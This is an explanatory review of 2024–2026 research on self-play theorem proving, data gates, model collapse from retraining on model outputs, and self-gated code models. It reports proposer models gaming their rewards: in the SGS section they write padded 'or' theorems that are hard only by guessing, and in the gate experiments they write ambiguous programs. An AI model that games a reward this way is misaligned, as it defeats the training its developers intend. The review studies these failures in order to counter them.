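In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play stops improving over long runs because the proposer learns to exploit its reward. Many problems are hard but solvable, and most of them do not help the solver learn anything it needs.

Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts from a fixed list of target problems, and the goal is to solve as many as possible. The list has 3,323 Lean statements, machine-translated from problems ranging from school to undergraduate level. To build it, Bailey and colleagues removed problems that existing provers solved easily, statements whose negation a prover could prove, and statements that GPT-5 mini classified as unprovable.

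SGS has a solver, a proposer called the Conjecturer and a judge called the Guide. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a prover with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the proposer writes one simpler, related theorem for each target that the solver has not yet solved. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on the accepted proofs of problems that it solved in at most half its attempts.

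The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The first factor is $1-s$, except that it is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the round. The second is the Guide's score:

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}))$$

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Three invented theorems show how the factors interact:

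| Proposed theorem | Solved | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | $R_{\text{guide}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lemma that helps with the target | 1 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6.1 |
| Related lemma with a spare assumption | 4 of 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Related claim with many unrelated alternatives | 1 of 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the factors multiply, a badly formed problem gets a low reward even if it is hard but solvable. SGS then rescales the rewards in each round to between 0 and 1.

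The Guide is a copy of the model that does not change during training, but people set its standards, so the method is not fully self-contained. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the proposer's problems, identified their flaws and revised the instructions until the Guide penalized them. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model followed the required format only about half the time.

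### What happened without the judge

The main run went through the targets more than 230 times. By round 200, after 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts at each. The solver is much smaller, but it had many more attempts at each target because it had been training on them throughout.

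The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets is more informative. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's share of targets solved and extended it to estimate where the method would level off. The estimated limit for SGS was 7% higher than for the best ordinary method. SGS also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that the ordinary run never solved. However, SGS generated about twice as many outputs, and a second ordinary run might also have solved some of those targets.

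They then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best; fitted limit 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted limit 65.5% |
| Fixed proposer | Yes | No | No | Better than ordinary training, worse than the two above |
| No target | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary training |

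Without the Guide, the proposer shifted after about 4 million outputs to writing theorems whose conclusions were long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues give the share of such conclusions as over 80% in one place and near 100% in another, compared with less than 10% among the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the Guide, both the share and the length stayed close to those of the targets.

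A small invented example shows why "or" is attractive:

```lean
theorem which_one (x : Int) (h : x * x = 4) :
    x = 7 ∨ x * x = 4 ∨ x < -10 :=
  Or.inr (Or.inl h)
```

The symbol `∨` means "or", and proving any one alternative proves the theorem. Here the second alternative is the assumption `h`, and `Or.inr (Or.inl h)` selects it. If a theorem has eight alternatives and only one is provable, a solver that picks one at random succeeds about once in eight attempts, which is the success rate that scores highest under $1-s$. The problem is difficult only because the solver has to guess which alternative to prove.

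The proposer without a Guide produced far more solvable problems than the full system, but the solver learned less from them. Lean checked every proof in both versions. The reward did not measure whether a theorem would help with anything else.

This failure had a small measured effect, since the fitted limits differ by only 1.6 percentage points. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the limit by about 1.1%, so Bailey and colleagues treat smaller differences with caution. Leaving out the last 30% of the SGS data lowered its limit by 1.6%, as much as the whole effect of the Guide. The stronger evidence for the Guide is that the version with it was ahead at every point in training. Even a proposer that wrote mostly "or" statements did much better than no proposer.

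Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more. The version without targets also lacked the Guide, so it should be compared with the "No Guide" run. Without targets, the proposer was asked only for an interesting and non-trivial theorem from any area of mathematics. It wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver solved no more targets than with ordinary training. The targets are also outside information, because people originally chose them.

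A fixed proposer, like the one that writes variants for AlphaProof, cannot learn to exploit a reward. It helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote, and fewer and fewer of them remained useful for training.

The solver can also ruin the proposer's training. When Bailey and colleagues replaced the solver's update rule with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the solver's entropy collapsed. It then solved nearly every problem on either all of its attempts or none, so almost every proposed theorem received zero reward and the proposer stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as using CISPO without a proposer.

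For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the solver trained on more and more of the related theorems as it came closer to solving each target. This would happen if training on those theorems helped it solve the target. It would also happen if the solver were just getting better at that kind of mathematics, because the target and the simpler related theorems would then become solvable at around the same time.

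### A gate on the training data

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) study what happens when invented problems, unlike the "or" theorems, may have no definite answer. They separate two decisions that self-play systems often combine, which problems enter the training data and how to reward the answers.

In the main task, the proposer writes a Python program and an input for it, and the solver predicts the output. A data gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in the right format enters the training data.

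The solver is rewarded either for matching Python's output (the external version) or according to the share of its 16 attempts that give the same answer (the intrinsic version). In both versions, the proposer earns one minus the solver's accuracy, which is measured against Python's output in the external version and against the proposer's own claim about the output in the intrinsic one. An unanswerable problem therefore earns the proposer the maximum reward, whereas in *Absolute Zero* the proposer earns nothing when every attempt fails.

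Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps in seven configurations. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the small language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
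| External | External | On | 71% | 61% |
| External | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 60% |
| External | External | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Intrinsic | External | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| External | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

On the Python task, accuracy with the gate was close to 70%, even when neither reward used Python's output. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% whatever the reward. The gated runs also improved on two tasks outside the training data, finding inputs and writing programs.

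The third row is remarkable because agreement rewards often make models worse. The only outside signal in that run was the gate, which checks that a program executes and gives a repeatable output, but not whether the solver's answer is right. The run still came within 4 points of the one that used Python's output throughout. But it lasted only 700 steps, and the most stable agreement-reward run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps, so the gate may delay collapse rather than prevent it.

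### Why correct rewards failed on Python

The surprising rows are the two in which Python's actual output determined the solver's reward and accuracy still fell to almost nothing. Consider this program:

```python
def f(words):
    return list(set(words))[0]
```

Suppose a program puts the words "red", "green" and "blue" into a set, which has no fixed order, and returns the first. It may return a different word each time it runs, because Python randomizes how it stores text in sets. Even a solver that analyzes the program perfectly has to guess, and it gets no reward for answering "blue" if the run that produced the answer key returned "green". Programs whose output depends on side effects or on how Python displays decimal numbers cause similar problems.

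The proposer is rewarded for such programs because the solver fails on them, and they eventually filled the training data. The reward still compared answers correctly with Python's output, but that output was arbitrary, so the reward no longer measured anything the solver could learn.

The small language has no such programs because it guarantees a definite answer, which the gate has to enforce in Python. The solver with an external reward stayed close to its starting score there even without a gate. This qualifies the claim by Pu and colleagues that no reward is enough without a gate, because a correct reward alone can prevent collapse if every possible problem has one answer. But the reward did not produce clear learning. Even the gains with the gate are uncertain in this language, since the test had only 150 problems and each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

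With an agreement reward and the gate off, accuracy fell in both languages because of sharpening. On the Python task, the solver's attempts agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps, but almost none of its answers were right. The reward gave more weight to bad problems because the solver's attempts could converge more easily on an arbitrary answer to an ambiguous program than on the right answer to a sound one.

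### A better-informed proposer and a faster collapse

Two of the failing Python runs differ only in the information used to reward the proposer. One used Python's output, and the other used the proposer's own claims. The run that used Python's output collapsed faster, although both ended near zero.

Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing cleaner programs when it has access to the real outputs. The solver's 16 attempts at a messy program may give many different answers, so no answer gets much reward. Several attempts at a clean one are likely to give the same answer, right or wrong, and the agreement reward quickly reinforces it. Better problems therefore speed up learning of whatever the solver's reward favours, which here is agreement.

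The evidence for the paradox is limited. The same pair of rewards was stable with the gate on, so the paradox appears only in training that is already failing. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished with the higher score, 38% against 18%.

### A leaking gate

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let the gate admit a fraction of the programs it should have rejected. The fraction is the chance that a bad program gets in, not the share of bad programs in the training data. If half the proposals are bad, a 40% leak makes about 29% of the admitted programs bad. Both rewards were intrinsic in these runs.

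As the leak grew, the damage appeared on some measures before others. At a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the output-prediction test barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak but fell to 0.4% at 40%. The collapse was not visible in a broader test that averaged several tasks. The score on that test was 32.9% at a 40% leak, slightly above its starting level, and fell below that level only at a 70% leak.

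A gate that accepts every good program and 40% of the bad ones has J = 0.6, well above zero, the point at which Rad and colleagues predict that learning fails. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In self-play, accepting a bad problem leads the proposer to write more like it, whereas the earlier theory assumes a fixed set of problems. But the comparison is loose, because J here describes errors in judging problems, while the theory concerns errors in judging answers.

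In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the same leak from the start lowered accuracy by less than a point. Chance differences between runs may account for some of the discrepancy.

Even with a strict gate, the solver stagnated after step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly from problems already in the collection. By the end, less than 1% of the proposer's output entered the training data. Letting in more bad programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

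### Well-posed problems and useful ones

Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more than the reward, but Bailey and colleagues improved their system by changing the proposer's reward. Both results can hold because the two systems were missing different things.

In SGS, Lean already does much of what the gate does. If the proposer writes a false theorem, Lean accepts no proof of it, so the theorem adds nothing to the solver's training, which uses only accepted proofs. The "or" statements would also pass any gate that tests whether a problem has a definite, checkable answer, so such a gate can keep training stable while the problems become pointless.

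The Guide scores relevance and style, so it might well give a high mark to a clear, relevant program whose output changes from run to run. Its scores affect only the proposer's later behaviour, not what enters the training data now. Pu and colleagues regard the two methods as independent and suggest combining them.

"Collapse" also covers outcomes of very different severity. A model fell from 14% to almost zero when the programs were ambiguous, whereas a model with pointless theorems still improved but levelled off slightly lower.

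### Diversity in a graph of theorems

Chen and Li explain mathematically how a proposer can produce ever more theorems without much variety. They treat all theorems as points in a graph and link two theorems if every prover of a given type has a similar chance of proving each. A simple proposer starts from a theorem the prover can already prove and moves to a random neighbour. Since neighbours are about equally hard, the prover has a fair chance of proving the new theorem, and training on that proof makes the prover reliable on it.

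Their first result concerns quantity. Suppose that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the links from its members lead out of the set. Suppose also that after each round of training the prover is reliable on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of its training theorems. Then the number of theorems it can prove after $t$ rounds is at least a constant times

$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^{2t}$$

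In an infinite tree where every theorem has four neighbours, $\kappa$ is 2, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round. In a single long chain of theorems, a set of any size has only two links leading out of it, so the condition fails.

A prover could achieve exponential growth just by proving ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of something the prover knows, since it might reach these by reasoning when it is used. For example, 200 theorems might form two groups of 100, with links between all the members of a group but almost none between the groups. A prover that knows six theorems in one group can reach about 100 theorems in one step, while a prover that knows three in each can reach all 200.

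They turn this into a score for a training distribution $D$:

$$\text{Div}_\tau(D) = \frac{1}{\sum_x q_\tau(x)^2/\pi(x)}$$

Here $q_\tau(x)$ is the probability that a random walk starting from a theorem drawn from $D$ is at theorem $x$ after $\tau$ steps, and $\pi(x)$ is the share of time an endless random walk would spend at $x$. In the example, training theorems spread evenly over one group score about 0.5, and theorems spread over both groups score the maximum of 1.

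Chen and Li's improved proposer looks a few steps ahead and prefers neighbours that lead to different places. If each group has 1,000 theorems and each theorem has links to four other groups, a random proposer leaves its group about once in 250 steps, while the improved one leaves in about four steps out of five. The proof covers only very regular graphs of this kind, but they expect the method to help in other clustered graphs.

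The diversity score would penalize a proposer that kept writing variations on one idea, as STP's and Minimo's tend to, but it would not detect pointless theorems. A prover could score highly by knowing trivial facts from every branch of mathematics. The untargeted proposer in SGS could choose any area of mathematics, but it did not help the solver.

### Measuring a theorem's worth

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat developed the Automated Mathematician (AM), an early attempt to measure interest directly. Poesia and colleagues recount that AM proposed concepts and conjectures and judged them by a set of principles and by evidence it had gathered itself. It arrived at the definition of prime numbers and the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. AM did not try to prove its conjectures, so its abilities were roughly the opposite of Lean's, with a standard for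 what was worth stating but no way to establish that a statement was true.

Like AM's principles, the Guide's rubric encodes human judgements about what makes a good theorem. It is easier to test because it concerns usefulness for a particular target, and Lean can confirm when the solver has proved that target.

*Designing Game of Theorems* (Nagashima, 2019) proposes a way to estimate this kind of usefulness without a written rubric. Two versions of a prover search for a proof of a target such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each prover breaks the target into smaller goals, and its search rules imply how important each goal is. Each prover then tries to prove the goals its opponent proved, and scores points according to the importance that the opponent's search gave them. The winner becomes the basis for the next pair. Nagashima presented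 this as an early design, without experiments. Because the estimates come from the provers themselves, if both search in the wrong direction, they will earn points for irrelevant lemmas.

Bailey and colleagues suggest a correction for the Guide that would also apply here. The Guide could learn from the training record to give high scores to the kinds of theorem after which the solver soon proved the target. Usefulness would then depend on an event that Lean can verify, but it would still mean usefulness for targets that somebody had already chosen.

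## Repeated retraining on the model's own output

Self-play still scores the solver's answers, even when the model wrote the problems. A simpler loop uses no score. It samples text from a model, trains the next model to imitate that text, and repeats. Researchers call each round a "generation", and they call the deterioration that often follows "model collapse". Their main worry is that developers train new models on web data, which includes text written by earlier models.

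Imitation here means ordinary supervised training, in which the next model learns to give high probability to the sampled text. If the current model has distribution $Q$ and its successor has distribution $R$, the successor's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[-\log R(y)] = H(Q) + \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The successor cannot change the first term, the entropy of $Q$, and the second is zero only when $R = Q$. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, every generation is therefore an exact copy of the first. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, stress that nothing in this copying pushes the model to improve. Any change between generations has to come from finite samples, imperfect fitting, or sampling settings that distort the model's probabilities.

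### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see in a model with only two parameters, the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution (bell curve). The mean starts at 0 and the variance at 1. In each generation, we draw $n$ numbers from the current curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the sample most probable. The new mean is the sample's average, and the new variance is the average squared distance from it.

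A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true mean, so the new variance comes out slightly too small:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

With $n = 100$, the curve loses 1% of its variance per generation on average, and 100 generations leave $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. The average of $n$ draws misses the current mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$, and nothing pulls it back. Adding up these errors gives

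$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_t^2] = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

which is exactly the variance that the curve has lost on average. For $n = 100$:

| Generations | Expected variance | Root-mean-square distance of the mean from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| In the limit | 0 | 1 |

The curve ends as a spike, typically about one original standard deviation from where it started, in a random direction. Loss of variety and random drift occur together because the same sampling error causes both. If the process were run a thousand separate times, each run would end with almost no variety, but the spikes would be spread about as widely as the original numbers.

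Larger samples slow both effects. With $n = 10{,}000$, the variance falls by about 1% over 100 generations, and the mean moves by about 0.1. For small samples, the expected variance overstates how much a typical run keeps, because a few runs stay wide and raise the average. With $n = 100$, a typical run keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 generations.

### Collapse in a language model

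*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), is the best-known account of the problem. Their theorem about Gaussians uses a corrected variance estimate, which divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays the same, but they prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The expected variance doesn't fall because the variance grows in rare runs. In those runs the mean also moves so far that its expected squared distance from the start, averaged over all runs, increases without limit.

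They give a similar argument for a finite list of possible outputs, which is closer to text. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a generation of 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear and the next model copies the sample's frequencies exactly, it can never return. Rare phrases disappear first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. Eventually only one output remains, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. Zenil and colleagues measure variety here as the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, each generation of $N$ samples multiplies this chance by $1-1/N$, the same factor as for the Gaussian's variance.

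A neural network does not copy frequencies exactly. It may give a missing phrase some probability, which lets the phrase return, but it may also give probability to text that the original model would never have written. Shumailov and colleagues attribute such errors to limits on what a network can represent and to imperfect training.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 after each one. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

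Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations, which were trained without any original data. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. The later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also a growing share of text that the first model would never have produced.

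In addition to finite sampling, the experiment used beam search to produce the models' text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the model's probabilities, so it favours common phrases in every generation, however large the dataset.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In these experiments, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, but old text usually stays on the web when new text appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data with accumulating it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and sampled a new dataset from it, as large as the original. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new dataset replaced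 the old data, but stayed level or fell when they added it to all the earlier data.

Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the benefit by itself. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

The arithmetic is simple for the mean of the bell curve. Under accumulation, generation $i$ adds one batch to a dataset that then contains $i$ batches. The new mean is the old mean plus only $1/i$ of the new batch's sampling error:

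$$\mu_i = \mu_{i-1} + \frac{e_i}{i}$$

The squared error therefore grows by an amount proportional to $1/i^2$, and the sum of these amounts never exceeds 1.65 times the first. With replacement, every generation adds the full amount. With growing synthetic datasets, generation $i$ adds $1/i$, whose sum grows slowly but without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the corresponding results for linear regression, where the bound under accumulation is an upper limit on the error. In units of the first generation's error, the three sums are:

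| Generations | Replace | Replace with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Error can be large even when it is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, and under accumulation the error kept rising slowly. The models still generated faces of both sexes but stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer theory predicts lasting degradation in some settings even if real data make up a constant share of every dataset.

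The other main remedy, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out, is to add new real data in each generation. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint, suggests that even a small share of real data can make a large difference. Zhang retrained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on WikiText-2 for ten generations. Perplexity rose from 31 to 208 without real data, but was still about 30 at the end with 10% real data.

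Perplexity did not show the damage at first. In the run without real data, it improved from 31 to 25 over the first three generations, while the entropy of the model's predictions fell from 3.48 to 2.12. In a separate run on children's stories, Zhang tried to restore models from different generations. Brief training with 0.5% real data brought perplexity to 57 for the generation 4 model, but only to 124 for the generation 8 model. Longer training with 10% real data brought every model tested to between 37 and 41. In that run, at least, later models could still be repaired, but they needed more real data and longer training.

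### A random seed mistaken for collapse

Theory predicts slow damage when samples are large, yet some experiments report repeated phrases within ten generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, preprint, September 2026) traces one kind of fast collapse to the random number generator.

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, sending one seed with a batch of prompts gives every prompt the same random numbers at the same step. If the experimenter reuses that seed in the next generation, vLLM draws the same numbers again.

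To choose a token, vLLM draws a positive random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its number, and takes the token with the largest result. If a token has probability $p$ and its number is $x$, it wins with probability

$$w = \exp\left(-x\,\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

averaged over the numbers for the other tokens. Take a token with a probability of 10% that happens to get a small number, 0.05. The formula gives 64%, so in a batch that shares its random numbers, a token that should appear in a tenth of the texts can appear in most of them. Suppose training then moves the model halfway towards that share, to 37%. When the same number returns in the next generation, the token's winning chance is 92%.

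Liu and Han tested eight base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, each 8 to 16 words long. A filter removed very short or repetitive texts, and they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 of the rest. Most runs lasted three generations. They measured variety mainly by the share of four-word sequences that were distinct.

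With a shared, repeated seed, seven of the eight models fell to between 4.5% and 38% by the third generation, from about 98% at the start. With a separate seed for every text, all seven stayed at 98% or higher. Two models ran under every combination:

| Same numbers for the whole batch | Same numbers in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2% | 5.1% |
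| Yes | No | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The fast loss happens only with both kinds of repetition. By the third generation, it has also changed the models themselves. When Liu and Han gave every text its own seed again, 46% of StableLM-2-1.6B's outputs still opened with the phrase that had filled all of them before.

At least one published study seeded its samples in a similar way. In data that Kazdan and colleagues released from one iteration, about three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not know how much this affected that study's results, and they did not check other reports of fast collapse.

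### Word salad without a shared seed

In the runs with independent seeds, which lack this fault, five of the eight models drifted slowly. Their outputs grew longer and somewhat harder to predict. By the third generation, perplexity under a separate model, GPT-2-large, had risen by a third in the least affected of the five and had about doubled in the most affected. StableLM-2-1.6B barely changed over two more generations.

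The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B, from IBM, wrote word salad in the second generation and loops of brackets and punctuation in the third. Two Qwen models declined more slowly, into lists of words and switches between languages. The table gives the share of texts containing a run of at least six symbols, meaning characters that are not letters, digits or spaces:

| Generation | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Each of the other five |
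|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 1–4% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 4% | 1–4% |
| 2 | 34% | 17% | 11% | 1–4% |
| 3 | 93% | 37% | 19% | 1–4% |

A second Granite run with different seeds reached 78%. All three models still scored well on the main measure of variety, because their nonsensical outputs all differed from one another.

This is direct evidence that retraining without reward can make a model's output look random. The process differs from an entropy bonus with a constant reward, which leads the model to choose all tokens with equal probability. Granite's symbol loops were repetitive and had lower perplexity than the word salad before them.

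Finite samples alone are a poor explanation. With 2,100 samples, the bell curve would lose about 0.14% of its variance in three generations. A language model has far more parameters that sampling error can disturb, but the five stable models trained on the same number of texts. The sampling settings may matter more. Liu and Han used penalties that made tokens less likely once they had appeared in a text, and dropped the least probable tokens at each step. Each generation therefore learned from less repetitive text than the model would have produced without the penalties, then generated its own text under the same penalties. This could push a model towards increasingly strange words, although no one has tested this explanation on these three models.

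Other features of the design should have protected the models. Every generation started again from the sound base model, and every text began with words written by people. But the evidence covers only small models and one training recipe, with a single run for most conditions. Liu and Han say they did not test whether the incoherence depends on the recipe or the prompts.

### Code models that review their own code

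A data gate can add outside information to this loop by deciding which outputs the next generation may imitate, as in self-play. If the gate accepts output $y$ with probability $g(y)$, the next model trains on the distribution

$$Q_{\text{accepted}}(y) = \frac{Q(y)\,g(y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. A gate that accepts only correct programs would move the model towards correctness. A gate that gives every output the same chance changes nothing, because $g$ and $Z$ cancel.

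Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared training with and without gates on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs, the gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection for 3,000 steps. One of the two external gates accepted any program that compiled, and the other accepted any program that was long enough and not too repetitive. The two self-gates each kept a quarter of 20,000 programs. One kept the programs to which the model assigned the highest probability, and the other kept those for which the model assigned the highest probability to the word "good" relative to "bad".

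Every version ended below its starting point. The table gives accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, with the better gate of each kind:

| Model | Start | No gate | External gate | Self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

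Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires external verification, because a model's approval of its own code can rise while its accuracy falls. They observed this with the "good" or "bad" gate, and proved that a self-gate has no effect once it gives all the model's outputs the same score. But their results do not show an advantage for the external gates they tested. Three of the four models had their best final HumanEval+ score with the self-gate. On MBPP+, a similar set of problems, two of the four did best with no gate.

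Neither external gate checks whether a program solves its task. In the last round for the Qwen model, the compilation gate raised the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90%, yet the model had lost most of its ability to solve problems. In the self-play experiments by Pu and colleagues, a gate that checked little more than whether programs ran was enough to keep training stable, but that training also used a reward that scored the solver's answers.

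The comparison also favours the self-gates because they always discarded three quarters of the programs, while the compilation gate rejected only about a tenth of the Qwen model's programs by the last round. A fairer comparison would use equally strict gates and include one that runs tests for correctness. In another experiment, making 5% of the training data fresh, verified code did not help. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when it trained only on filtered synthetic code and 36% when it trained on unfiltered code. Song and colleagues describe their robustness results as single-seed, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

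### How quickly outside data can shrink

Zenil and colleagues offer a simple model of how much outside correction is needed. Let $P$ be a fixed reference distribution, such as human text, and let each generation mix in a share $a_t$ of it:

$$Q_{t+1} = a_t P + (1-a_t)\,Q_t$$

After each generation, the remaining difference between $Q$ and $P$ is $1-a_t$ times what it was, so after $t$ generations the fraction left is

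$$B_t = (1-a_0)(1-a_1)\cdots(1-a_{t-1})$$

If no share is 1, this goes to zero exactly when the sum of the shares is infinite. The share can therefore shrink towards zero, provided it does not shrink too fast. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and its latest version corrects the stronger claim that the share has to stay above some fixed minimum.

If the share is $1/(t+2)$, starting at a half, then a third, then a quarter, the sum of the shares grows without limit and the remaining difference is $1/(t+1)$, which tends to zero. If the share is $1/(t+2)^2$, starting at a quarter, then a ninth, the sum is finite and the remaining difference is $(t+2)/(2t+2)$, which never falls below a half.

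| Generations | Difference left, share $1/(t+2)$ | Difference left, share $1/(t+2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

These figures assume exact mixing. If each generation instead trains on $N_t$ samples, sampling error has to shrink faster than the correction. Zenil and colleagues show that it is enough for the outside shares $a_t$ to have an infinite sum and for $N_t a_t$, the expected number of outside examples in generation $t$, to grow without limit. The amount of outside data can therefore keep growing while its share falls toward zero. In their example, the share is $1/(t+2)$ and the sample size is $(t+2)^2$. At generation 98, the share is 1%, or 100 of 10,000 examples. At generation 998, it is 0.1%, or 1,000 of 1,000,000 examples.

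The paper's subtitle makes a much larger claim, that self-improvement and the Singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) are "not near without symbolic model synthesis". The grounding model can't establish this because it measures success as closeness to a fixed distribution $P$. The best possible outcome is to match $P$, and surpassing it isn't defined. A prover that finds a proof no human has written is moving away from human text in a useful direction, but under this model that counts as error.

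Zenil and colleagues accept that proof checkers, game rules and measured running times can guide improvement even when nearly all the training data are synthetic. They define symbolic model synthesis as building and testing explicit structures such as programs or equations, so a neural network that does this qualifies. By this definition, systems such as AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve arguably qualify already, and the paper itself describes leading developers as adopting such methods. This leaves the narrower conclusion that imitation alone does not push a model to improve, which follows from the loss formula.

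Even that conclusion applies only to imitation. A majority-vote reward also uses no outside judgement of correctness, yet it raised accuracy for a time in the experiments by He and colleagues. Zenil and colleagues would count the vote as an additional objective, and they note that more computation can help a system use information it already has. Their equations do not determine how far such gains can go before the system needs new information from outside.

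## Reasoning text that no reward examines

Repeated retraining uses no reward, while ordinary RLVR rewards only part of what the model writes. A reasoning model first produces a long working text, called its chain of thought, and then an answer or a proof. The checker evaluates only the answer or proof, so many different chains of thought earn the same reward.

Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left from 12 boxes of 8 after someone removes 5. Here are two possible working texts:

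- "Twelve boxes of 8 pencils make 96. Taking away 5 leaves 91."
- "box 12·8 ok 96 wanted, give off 5 so-so 91."

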